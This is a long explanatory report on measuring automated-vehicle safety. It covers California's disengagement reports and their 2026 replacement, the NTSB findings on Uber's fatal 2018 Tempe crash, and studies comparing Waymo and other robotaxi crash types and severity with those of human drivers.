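Of the 259 crashes that Sinha, Vu and colleagues studied, 62% were rear-end collisions, and the automated vehicle was at fault in only 12%. A safety driver can do little to avoid being hit from behind, and the software may not have failed in any way the rule would count. Because such crashes can happen without a takeover, they don't fit well with the view that disengagements form the wide base of an accident pyramid.

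The software may still contribute to these crashes. Sinha and her co-authors suggest that automated cars react faster than the drivers behind them expect, so a car that brakes early and often may cause crashes without being blamed for them. But a safety driver who finds the braking merely overcautious has no reason to take over, so disengagement reports would miss the problem.

Two things complicate the comparison between Cruise and Waymo. Cruise did most of its testing in San Francisco, where any car gets hit more often than on a suburban road, so the difference is partly due to the streets. Crash counts can also include crashes that happened while a human was driving, as 46% did in the 2014–2020 data, but the crash rates leave out the miles driven by hand. Some of those crashes may have happened a few seconds after a human took over. Sinha and her co-authors asked the DMV to require reporting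 the cause of a disengagement whenever a crash follows it, which would have let researchers link the disengagement and crash records.

### The crash that didn't happen

Even an accurate disengagement report cannot show what the software would have done if the safety driver had not taken over. Statisticians call this censoring, which means that observation ends before the outcome occurs. The crashes a company records during testing are the ones its drivers failed to prevent, so they are a poor sample of the crashes its software would cause alone. Censoring also affects the takeover logs kept by Tesla owners and Uber's intervention rate from before its test car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

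In the invented example, A's drivers caught all 40 errors, and A's software caused no crashes. If one uncaught error in ten leads to a crash, the software would have caused four crashes without the drivers, but the public record would not show this.

Engineers use simulation to estimate which takeovers prevented crashes. They reconstruct the scene from the car's log up to the moment of the takeover, including the positions and speeds of everyone nearby, then let the software keep driving in the simulator. If the simulated car hits something, the impact speed gives an estimate of delta-V and so of the likely injury. This is a big improvement on a simple count of disengagements because it separates a takeover that prevented a scrape from one that may have saved a life.

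Simulating what would have happened without a disengagement is difficult because engineers also have to simulate the other road users. Suppose a safety driver brakes because a cyclist is edging out of a side street. The log records how the cyclist reacted to a car that braked, but the engineers need to know how the cyclist would have reacted if it hadn't. If they replay the recorded movements, the simulated cyclist doesn't respond to the car, which may cause a crash that a real cyclist would have avoided. If they give the simulated cyclist good reflexes, the crash may disappear. Usually the best they can do is run many versions and report a probability, which depends on assumptions about human behaviour that are hard to check in rare emergencies.

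Simulation also misses some of the hazards that the software misses. If the sensors never registered an object, a reconstruction built from their data may leave it out, and the simulated car will drive safely along an empty road. The company also usually tests its own software in its own simulator and has a commercial interest in the result.

Driverless cars have no safety driver to grab the wheel a second before impact, so they produce almost no disengagements, although the old definition could in principle cover them. In the last year of California's reports, 4.192 million of the 9 million test miles were driverless, according to the Assembly committee. Crash data from these miles is uncensored, because no safety driver steps in to prevent crashes, and that makes it better for measuring risk. But disengagements are largely unavailable as a warning signal once the software drives without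 a human backup.

Removing safety drivers also biases the disengagement rate for the miles still driven with them. A company will probably remove its drivers first on the streets it knows best, so its remaining disengagements come from newer and harder places. Its reported rate may get worse while its software improves.

In October 2021, a driverless test car run by Pony.ai hit a centre divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its software shutting down. Small rounding errors had caused a diagnostic function to indicate that the car had lost track of its location. With a safety driver ready to steer, the same shutdown might have appeared only as a software-initiated disengagement in an annual total. An engineer could still have learned a lot from the log of that event, whatever the company's disengagement rate was.

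### Why California changed the rule

The California DMV replaced disengagement reports in April 2026. Commenters on the draft rules had argued that the reporting was burdensome and counted routine deactivations unrelated to safety. The DMV agreed, writing in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

The DMV also described the old rule as requiring companies to report any deactivation, including routine ones, but the California Code of Regulations required reports only of failures and takeovers needed for safety. Precautionary takeovers could meet that test, but switching the system off at the end of a shift couldn't. Some of the overreporting may therefore have come from companies interpreting the rule too broadly. This supports the complaint about inconsistent data more than it supports the argument against the definition itself.

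Public rankings also create bad incentives. If investors and journalists reward a low disengagement rate, a company has a reason to tell its drivers to wait a little longer before taking over. B got its low rate this way in the example above, and the practice is dangerous on public roads.

In 2018, the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog defended crash and disengagement reports as a "window into the state of self-driving technology" and argued that they showed the cars still needed a human driver, according to Automotive Testing Technology International. This is a more modest use of the data than ranking companies. If drivers must take over every few miles for safety reasons, the system clearly isn't ready to run without them, but a low disengagement rate doesn't show that a system is ready.

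A trend within one company can still be informative despite the critics' objections, because it avoids some of the differences between companies. Favarò and colleagues suggested that if a company's cumulative count of disengagements flattens as miles accumulate, its technology is improving. Sinha, Vu and colleagues tested the idea on Google, whose car project became Waymo and which had driven 63% of all the autonomous miles reported up to 2019. Disengagements started by the software leveled off, but those started by drivers rose slightly per mile.

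They give two explanations. If the drivers were taking over in situations that the software would have handled, the flattening curve means that the software got better. But experienced drivers might have learned to spot trouble early and step in before the software gave up. Then the count of software disengagements would fall even if the software had hardly improved. Sinha and her co-authors think the truth lies somewhere in between, and the filings can't settle it. (Boggs's finding that the software's share rises with months of testing points the other way from Google's trend, although it pools many companies.)

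A trend in the disengagement rate is useful when the streets, the drivers' instructions and the reporting policy stay the same. A company's own engineers can arrange this by driving a fixed route with each new version of the software. An outsider reading an annual report can't tell whether they did. Sinha, Chand and colleagues point out that moving into an unfamiliar area can raise the rate by itself.

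Under the new rule, companies must report takeovers made in response to a system failure. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires each monthly report to give the time and coordinates of every such takeover and a plain-language account of its cause. Companies can no longer leave out an event because a simulation showed that it would have ended safely without the takeover. The DMV can also demand sensor data from up to 30 seconds before the event, which would let it check a company's account.

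These changes help anyone looking for mechanism warnings. The new braking reports may be even more useful, because companies must name the type of object that triggered each hard stop, with "no recognized object" as one option. A cluster of hard stops with no recognized object would point to a fault that might get the car rear-ended and that the old reports could miss.

As a rate, the new measure keeps many of the old problems. The company still decides which takeovers count, but the test is now whether the software malfunctioned instead of whether safety required the takeover. Software that wrongly predicts a cyclist's path with high confidence may or may not count as malfunctioning. The list of possible causes includes weather and the actions of other road users, so the DMV seems to expect a broad reading, but a company could defend a narrow one. The company will also have a reason to prefer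 the narrow reading, because an application for a driverless testing permit must include the previous year's total of system failures.

The mileage data are also too coarse to compare companies fairly. Companies must report the coordinates of each failure and hard stop but only the total miles for each vehicle, split by type of permit. An analyst can see that a company's failures happened downtown but not how many miles it drove there, so they can't correct for harder streets. Censoring also remains a problem, because nobody can observe what would have happened without a takeover. If the 120-day delay ran from the day the DMV adopted the rules, companies started reporting in late August 2026, and there is almost no data yet.

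## What did Uber know before its test car killed a pedestrian in 2018?

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, a modified Volvo XC90, with a safety driver, whom Uber called an operator, behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's logs, the cabin video and Uber's list of earlier crashes for its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Journalists obtained internal figures on how often operators took over and an email in which a manager had warned executives. With these sources, we can test unusually well whether small events gave any warning of a fatal one.

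### Six seconds on Mill Avenue

According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the car was doing 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. Over the next few seconds, the software classified her several times, but never as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
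| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's movement from its type and past positions. Whenever it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her past positions and treated her as a new object. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and that an unknown object would stay put. Uber had not designed it to account for jaywalkers, so it assigned no destination to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. To predict that such a person would cross, it had to keep classifying them as a pedestrian long enough to use their speed.

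The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking force faster than a set limit. The software then delayed braking for one second without alerting the operator. Uber told investigators that it had added this delay, called action suppression, because false alarms could otherwise cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision entirely. It was too late for that, so with 0.2 seconds left the car sounded an alert and began to plan a gentle slowdown, and it hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

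By a rough calculation, braking at the full 7 metres per second squared as soon as the software recognised the emergency would have cut the impact speed to under 20 mph. Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up would have prevented most of that reduction. After the crash, the company raised the limit fourfold.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. The factory system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in closed-course tests by Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, a standard Volvo XC90 also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed substantially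 before hitting it.

### The operator

Uber relied on the operator to intervene in emergencies, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. Cabin video shows her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her last look down began about six seconds before the crash and lasted five. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided Herzberg or hit her more slowly.

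The agency named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators, and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people who supervise a machine to stop watching it closely. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to make notes on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) noted that Cruise still used two people per car.

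### What Uber's records contained

Uber gave the NTSB a list of 37 crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, 25 times from behind and 8 times in a sideswipe. In two more, passing pedestrians damaged a stopped test car. In the remaining two, the test car hit a bent post that stuck out of a bicycle lane, and a parked car after the operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle.

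Uber's figures on interventions, its word for takeovers, come from leaks. In the week ending March 8, 2017, operators took over once every 0.8 miles, according to documents described in *Uber Sharply Lags Competition in Self-Driving Progress* (Morris, 2017). A year later, Uber was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona, while Waymo reported nearly 5,600 miles in California, according to the New York Times article *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayashi, 2018). Uber's cars had trouble with construction zones and with tall vehicles beside them. Cruise's figure was 1,250 miles per safety-related disengagement, according to an Ars Technica article reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2018).

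The gap between Uber's 13-mile target and Waymo's 5,600 miles overstates how far behind Uber was. Waymo's figure used California's narrow definition of a disengagement, while Uber separately counted all interventions, "critical" ones that prevented possible harm, and "bad experiences" such as harsh braking, according to IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention*. The 13-mile target seems to cover all interventions. Comparing Uber's critical interventions with Waymo's disengagements would be fairer, though still approximate because the companies drove on different streets.

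On March 13, 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, emailed the head of the self-driving unit, its vice president of software and five other executives and lawyers. The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* (2018) first reported the story, after checking his claims with current and former employees, according to Fortune (2018). Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the operator or the technology. Smart Cities Dive reported his claims that the cars hit something every 15,000 miles and that operators had to take control every one to three miles. He also complained that Uber had not properly trained its operators and did not always fire those who repeatedly broke the rules.

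Miller said that Uber was also slow to investigate incidents. He said that a car had swerved onto a Pittsburgh sidewalk and kept driving, and that the company "essentially ignored" this for days. Uber told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2018) that a manager had replied to Miller and planned to review his claims. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reported that Miller proposed putting a second person back in each car.

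Miller's collision figure is hard to reconcile with the list Uber gave investigators. IBTimes UK reported that the fleet drove over 20,000 miles a week. At that pace, Miller's rate of one collision every 15,000 miles comes to about a hundred in 18 months, but Uber's list has two. Miller may have counted damage done while a human was driving, or scrapes that nobody logged as crashes. Uber's list may also have been incomplete. The two counts differ about fiftyfold, so the base of a pyramid would depend heavily on which one was used.

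### Did the intervention rate indicate the danger?

It showed that the software could not yet be trusted to drive alone, which Uber did not dispute. But as with the invented companies A and B, the danger during testing also depended on how many errors the operators missed. Suppose the software makes an error that would cause a crash every 1,000 miles. If operators go from missing one error in a thousand to missing one in ten, the fleet crashes about a hundred times as often, while the intervention rate falls by only about a tenth.

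Uber's operators probably missed a larger share of errors because the company had cut to one operator per car. Uber could not detect this from the intervention rate, because an operator looking at her phone takes over less often than one watching the road. The company also had an incentive to reduce interventions. Its Arizona team hoped to give the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, a ride with no interventions, according to the New York Times report excerpted by Boing Boing (2018).

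The death occurred at the company with by far the most interventions, which fits the ranking of the companies. American roads see a little over one death per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have about a 6% chance of a death in 5 million miles, which is about three times what Uber's fleet would have covered in those 18 months at 20,000 miles a week. The death is therefore some evidence that Uber's testing was riskier than ordinary driving. But it is only one death, and a different operator on that shift might well have prevented it without changing Uber's intervention figures.

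### Had the same failure happened before?

After the NTSB's findings came out, Reuters reported at least two earlier crashes in which Uber's cars "may not have identified roadway hazards", according to The Truth About Cars' *NTSB* (2019). Only the collision with the bent post is a plausible match for the Tempe crash. In the crash with the parked car, the operator was steering to avoid a vehicle that had entered the operator's lane. In the post collision, as in Tempe, something was partly in the lane and neither the software nor the operator prevented the impact. But a post doesn't move, so lost tracking history could not have misled the software about its path. The published accounts also don't establish whether the software detected the post.

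Any earlier event that revealed the fault in path prediction probably did not end in a crash. Uber's fleet had driven that 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while the software was driving, and Uber's training prepared them for it. Sometimes the software may well have switched between classifications while a pedestrian crossed, with the operator braking or the person getting clear in time. A log of such an encounter would have been a true precursor, but the NTSB does not describe any, so nobody outside Uber can tell whether its engineers had one and missed it.

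Uber's engineers had built software that did not predict a crossing path for jaywalkers, while its trainers were teaching operators to expect them. Someone who compared the software with the training could have identified the hazard without crash data. Uber had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also served as safety manager.

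Uber's response to minor problems may even have made the car more dangerous. Engineers notice false alarms and needless hard braking every day, and Uber responded to them by delaying the brakes in every apparent emergency, including real ones.

Uber had much clearer warning about its operators. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its ban on phone use. It fired nine and retrained nine, although its policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while operating a car. It found them through cabin video, which supervisors seldom checked unless someone had reported a problem, so it probably missed others. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed the Tempe operator's video before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had won a performance award.

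One precursor came about 23 minutes before the crash, when the operator, on her first lap, looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of Mill Avenue. Nobody stepped in front of the car, and the event did not appear in any crash or intervention count, but it had as much potential for serious injury as the crash itself.

### Plain warnings or a weak programme?

Morris (2018), in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*, argued that Uber's cars had failed more often and more dramatically than competitors' for over a year while the company cut back on precautions. Miller's email strengthens that case because in it he identified badly supervised operators as a danger and proposed a sensible fix. Uber had only five days to act on the email before the crash, but the phone violations went back eleven months.

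The other view is that these problems showed the programme was badly run but did not point to the way Herzberg died. That seems right for the software, because damaged bumpers, trouble with construction zones and a car on a sidewalk would not have led an engineer to the discarded tracking history. Hindsight also makes the record look worse than it might have at the time, because nobody has published comparable emails and phone violations from a rival that had no fatal crash.

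But the crash required both a software failure and an inattentive operator, and Uber had specific, repeated evidence of operator inattention, which the NTSB named as the probable cause. A better intervention rate would not have helped an operator who wasn't looking. Uber knew that its software often needed operators to intervene, so 18 phone violations should have alarmed the company. It could have acted on them without knowing which fault would come next or which pedestrian would be in danger.

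When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people back in each car and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on, stopped delaying its own, and had the software keep an object's history when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

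## How do automated vehicles' crashes differ in type and severity from human drivers' crashes?

In most of the incidents on Uber's list, another vehicle hit Uber's car, but in Tempe Uber's car hit a pedestrian. If robotaxis' minor collisions usually differ from their serious ones in this way, a count of minor collisions is a poor guide to serious crashes. Two studies from 2026 sorted the federal crash reports by type and severity, and Waymo publishes a similar breakdown of its own crashes. There are few enough serious crashes to examine individually.

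### From 977 incidents to 159

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared robotaxis with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. They removed duplicates from the reports that companies filed under the Standing General Order between July 2021 and December 2024, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, those in which a human was driving, and those that weren't really crashes, such as running over debris, which left 736.

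Human drivers would not have reported most of these crashes. So the three researchers read each narrative and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company name on the car. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and kept both groups, 22% of the total, to avoid making the robotaxis look safer than they are. These judgements are subjective, but they are consistent with the filings, which mention police involvement in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the rest.

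The 736 crashes form a pyramid by injury severity, with 6 crashes involving serious injuries, 69 involving minor or moderate ones, and 641 involving none. The severity of the other 20 is unknown. The mix of crashes differs between the lower and upper levels, based on percentages calculated from the team's counts.

| Share of crashes, all companies | Too minor to report to police (577) | Possibly police-reportable (159) |
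|---|---|---|
| Automated vehicle was stopped beforehand | 64% | 38% |
| Reversing, or sideswipe in the same direction | 36% | 14% |
| Head-on, or one vehicle's front into another's side (T-bone) | 2% | 19% |

Some of this contrast comes from the method, which used the nature of the impact to decide which crashes were reportable. Still, sideswipes and reversing scrapes differ from T-bone crashes in more than severity, because they happen in different places, at different speeds and for different reasons.

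### Waymo rarely hits the car in front

Only Waymo publishes the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Its driverless cars had 64 possibly police-reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower for these crashes and 81% lower for crashes with an injury. The Waymo and human figures both exclude freeways.

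| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | 95% interval for Waymo's rate as a multiple of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-ending another vehicle | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | −91% | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Being rear-ended | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | −40% | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| T-bone or other angled impact | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | −61% | 0.26 to 0.59 |
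| Sideswipe | 9 | 0.18 | 0.77 | −77% | 0.12 to 0.45 |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | −85% | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| Hitting, or being hit by, a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | +19% | 0.38 to 3.69 |

The biggest reductions are in crashes that good driving alone can prevent, such as running into the car ahead or into a pole. Being rear-ended depends mostly on the driver behind, and the 40% reduction in those crashes could be chance because the interval just includes 1. The three crashes with cyclists are far too few to draw any conclusion from.

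In the police-reportable data, Waymos aren't rear-ended more often per mile than human drivers. This is evidence against early braking causing many rear-end crashes, as Sinha and her co-authors suggested. Early braking could still cause many gentle taps, which the comparison leaves out.

Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin. IIHS's summary of the study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reports the Austin figure as 4%. Waymo had only two crashes in about 555,000 miles there, too few for a reliable comparison.

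The San Francisco comparison is flawed because the human figures cover the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself. Waymo's benchmark, which is weighted by district and allows for unreported crashes, puts the injury-crash rate of human drivers in San Francisco at about five times the IIHS figure. Waymo's Phoenix results may look too good because Arizona's damage threshold for a police-reported crash is $300, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas.

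About half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Without mileage by speed limit, nobody can tell how much of Waymo's advantage comes from driving on slower streets. The data also stop at the end of 2024, when Waymo had driven less than a fifth of the miles it has now.

### The same question without mileage

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, avoided the mileage problem by asking only whether automated vehicles have the same kinds of crashes as human drivers. This method cannot show who crashes more often, but it can include every company that files reports. Jang compared 828 robotaxi and test-vehicle crashes from 2021 to 2024 with NHTSA's national sample of police-reported crashes. The results below are based mainly on the driverless crashes among the 828.

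The work is a single-author preprint in which a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each narrative and assigned it a crash type from the categories NHTSA uses for human crashes. Jang then applied two filters to remove trivial incidents. One kept only crashes with an evident injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. The other had the model judge whether a reasonable person would have called the police, much as Teoh and colleagues did. Jang counted a difference as real only if it appeared under both filters.

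Two crash types made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, had 0.23 to 0.46 times their share among human crashes. If they were 10% of human crashes, for example, they would be 2.3% to 4.6% of driverless ones. Single-vehicle crashes had 0.19 to 0.56 times their human share.

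Jang also compared how often automated vehicles struck another vehicle from behind with how often they were struck. Every two-vehicle rear-end crash has one striking vehicle and one struck, so the ratio among human drivers is 1. For driverless vehicles it was 0.121 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), or about one strike for every eight times struck. Teoh and colleagues counted two strikes and 13 times struck, a similar ratio of 0.15, but both studies use the same federal reports, so neither independently confirms the other.

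A ratio can be low because a car rarely hits anyone or because others hit it unusually often, for example if it brakes abruptly. Jang argues that the data don't show the second effect, since driverless cars in rear-end crashes were no more likely than human-driven ones to be stationary at impact (52% versus 65%). This isn't convincing, because a car hit while braking hard is still moving. Teoh and colleagues' rates are better evidence against the braking explanation.

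The crash-type results depend on the language model's classifications, which matched the companies' structured entries only 74% of the time. The model put too many crashes in the single-vehicle category, so its errors would have made that finding look weaker. Turns across another vehicle's path are harder to check because the structured entries don't record which way the vehicles were heading. When Jang used the recorded turns to set an upper limit on such crashes, the robotaxis' shortfall remained in the unweighted comparison but disappeared after he reweighted the human crashes to resemble robotaxi driving conditions.

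The model's classifications also tended to follow the companies' point of view. In 26 crashes, the contact points showed that the automated vehicle was the striking vehicle, but the model classified it that way in only 7, despite instructions to ignore fault. Jang therefore calculated the striking ratio from the contact points. Because companies write the narratives, a human reader might well make the same mistake.

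### Tow trucks and empty seats

Severity is harder to compare than crash type, because two common measures of it mean something different for a robotaxi.

Towing can be a misleading measure of severity. In Jang's full set of 2,450 incidents, only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, while only the other party's vehicle was towed in 159. Damage can't explain this difference, since the automated vehicle is usually standing still. Companies tow a car that can't resume driving itself, perhaps because of one broken sensor. If every tow counts as severe, reversing crashes look ten times as common among severe robotaxi crashes as among severe human-driver crashes. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained in the severe robotaxi group.

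Crashes can also be compared by injury, but a human-driven car always has somebody in it, while 31 of the 64 Waymos in Teoh and colleagues' comparison were empty. Of the empty Waymos, 81% were in crashes that damaged only property, compared with 55% of the occupied ones.

Jang estimated the size of this effect. Someone was hurt in 66% of the human drivers' crashes but only 28% of the driverless ones, a gap of about 38 percentage points. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44%, narrowing the gap to about 22 points. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. The correction is imperfect because cars carrying passengers may take different routes at different times from cars heading to a pickup.

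An empty car puts fewer people at risk, so it makes sense to count this as a benefit of robotaxis. But it makes the accident pyramid harder to use, because if demand grew and Waymo's cars were empty less often, injuries per crash would rise even if the cars drove exactly as before.

### Waymo's own breakdown

Waymo's figures through June 2026 show how many crashes of each type it had and how many human drivers would have had over the same distance.

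| Type of crash | Injury crashes: humans (expected) | Injury crashes: Waymo | Airbag crashes: humans (expected) | Airbag crashes: Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 57 | 34 |
| Intersection | 404 | 15 | 241 | 12 |
| Secondary (follows an earlier collision) | 55 | 23 | 30 | 19 |
| Head-on | – | – | 13 | 9 |
| Lateral, such as a sideswipe | 68 | 12 | 23 | 3 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 54 | 0 |
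| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | – | – |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | – | – |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | – | – |

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but about a sixth of human drivers'. Intersection crashes make up 8% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 40% of human drivers'. Waymo has almost eliminated the types of crashes that cause most of the harm among human drivers, and its remaining crashes are largely other people running into its cars. The reductions in head-on and secondary crashes with an airbag deployment are not statistically significant.

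Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 Waymo crashes with an injury or airbag deployment, reported between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in half of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. In 12 more, something hit a stopped Waymo from another direction, and in another 12 somebody ran into a moving one. Two involved no contact with the Waymo, and in four the fault was mixed or unclear. These counts rely on Waymo's own narratives, so Jang's warning about companies' framing applies to them too.

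The least severe collisions happen in the same way, but with less force. In a February 2026 report republished as Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a car waiting behind a Waymo at a red light in San Francisco rolled forward into it, and nobody was hurt. Delta-V was below 1 mph in 41% of Waymo's collisions, and many of those were probably like this one.

### The deaths and serious injuries

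Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, counted three fatal collisions involving Waymos up to late August 2026, none judged to be Waymo's fault.

In San Francisco in January 2025, a Tesla ran into vehicles stopped at a red light, one of them an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Tesla was travelling at about 95 mph, according to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents. Police arrested the Tesla's driver. NBC Bay Area described the crash as the first fatal one involving a driverless car.

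In Tempe in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was turning right and had yielded to a pedestrian. Less than a second later, another vehicle hit him and drove off, according to a Waymo spokesperson quoted in a local report that Boing Boing (2025) excerpted. He died in hospital. The published accounts give no speeds.

In Dallas in August 2026, an SUV hit a man who had walked into the road and knocked him into the opposite lane, where he and a Waymo collided. Police described the Waymo as hitting him. Waymo told reporters that its car had detected him and slowed to about 5 mph before he struck its left rear (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*). The empty car had been traveling at about 24 mph, and police said nobody was at fault (Alvarez, 2026, *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*).

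The serious injuries follow a similar pattern.

Just before 3 a.m. one day in June 2026, an SUV driving at high speed in Scottsdale swerved across two lanes and hit a Waymo stopped at a red light. An ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries. This account comes from Waymo's federal filing, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*.

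In Los Angeles in July 2026, a car hit a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard, crossed the centre line and struck the front left of a Waymo. The pedestrian was seriously hurt and two Waymo riders reported lesser injuries, according to the filing summarised in The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. A local news site ran the story as *Waymo Critically Injures Driver in Crash* (2026). If the filing is accurate, that headline is wrong about both which vehicle was responsible and who was seriously hurt.

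In Phoenix in November 2026, an oncoming vehicle travelling at speed hit one of two Waymos stopped at an intersection and pushed it into the other. Wong (2026) reported one life-threatening injury and two lesser ones in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*. A local station cited in The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* said the person in critical condition was the driver who hit the Waymo.

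Less severe crashes can be similar. In Atlanta in July 2026, a Jeep rear-ended an empty Waymo at 33 mph as the Waymo was turning, starting a fire that burned one of the Jeep's occupants, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *2 hurt after Waymo driverless car catches fire in Atlanta*.

These cases only partly match Waymo's official count. Its rates imply three serious crashes up to June 2026, two in San Francisco and one in the Phoenix area. The San Francisco and Tempe deaths would account for one in each area. The Scottsdale crash would be a second in the Phoenix area, but Waymo may not have counted it because police rated the driver's injury below "incapacitating" or because their report hadn't reached Waymo in time.

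### Different causes, with some exceptions

A driver whose foot slips off the brake at a red light and a driver going 95 mph may both hit a stopped Waymo, but for different reasons. If Waymo halved the number of minor collisions, say with brighter brake lights, just as many people would speed through San Francisco. For crashes in which another driver hits a stopped Waymo, the number of minor collisions per mile is therefore of very little use for predicting how many people will die.

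*Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in a model of 1,477 automated-driving crashes. The model linked lower injury classes mainly to who the other party was and how the vehicles were moving before the crash, and moderate or worse injuries more to the speed limit. These are associations, not proof of cause, and the model learned partly from synthetic crashes because real severe ones are scarce.

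The two kinds of crash could still rise and fall together. A fleet that spends more time stopped in traffic gives both careless and reckless drivers more chances to hit it, and a city with many bad drivers may have more of both. But the minor collisions would then reflect conditions in the city rather than how well the software drives.

Three other points count against a clean separation between the two.

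The pattern is specific to Waymo. Teoh and colleagues, whose data cover all companies, judged the automated vehicle the likely or possible main contributor in two of the six crashes with serious injuries, compared with 12 of the 104 police-reportable crashes without injury. Six crashes are too few to prove anything, but they don't support the idea that other parties always cause the serious crashes. Cruise's cars were involved in two of the six.

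A Waymo can also contribute to a crash by stopping in the wrong place. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways onto US-101 in the rain, and it stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles got around it, but the fifth, an SUV, collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain, so this counts as a minor-injury crash, but the fall could easily have killed them.

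A similar stop on a city street might only dent a bumper. In Denver in August 2026, a van driver said the Waymo ahead of him "just stopped" for no reason. He stopped behind it, but another car hit his van and pushed it into the Waymo. Waymo said its car was yielding to a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, according to CBS News' *Denver drivers question Waymo behavior after chain-reaction crash*. The crash was a low-speed version of the one on US-101, and a useful warning, if the van driver is right, but the Waymo was simply being driven with ordinary care if the company is right. Counting rear-end crashes doesn't distinguish unnecessary stops from careful ones.

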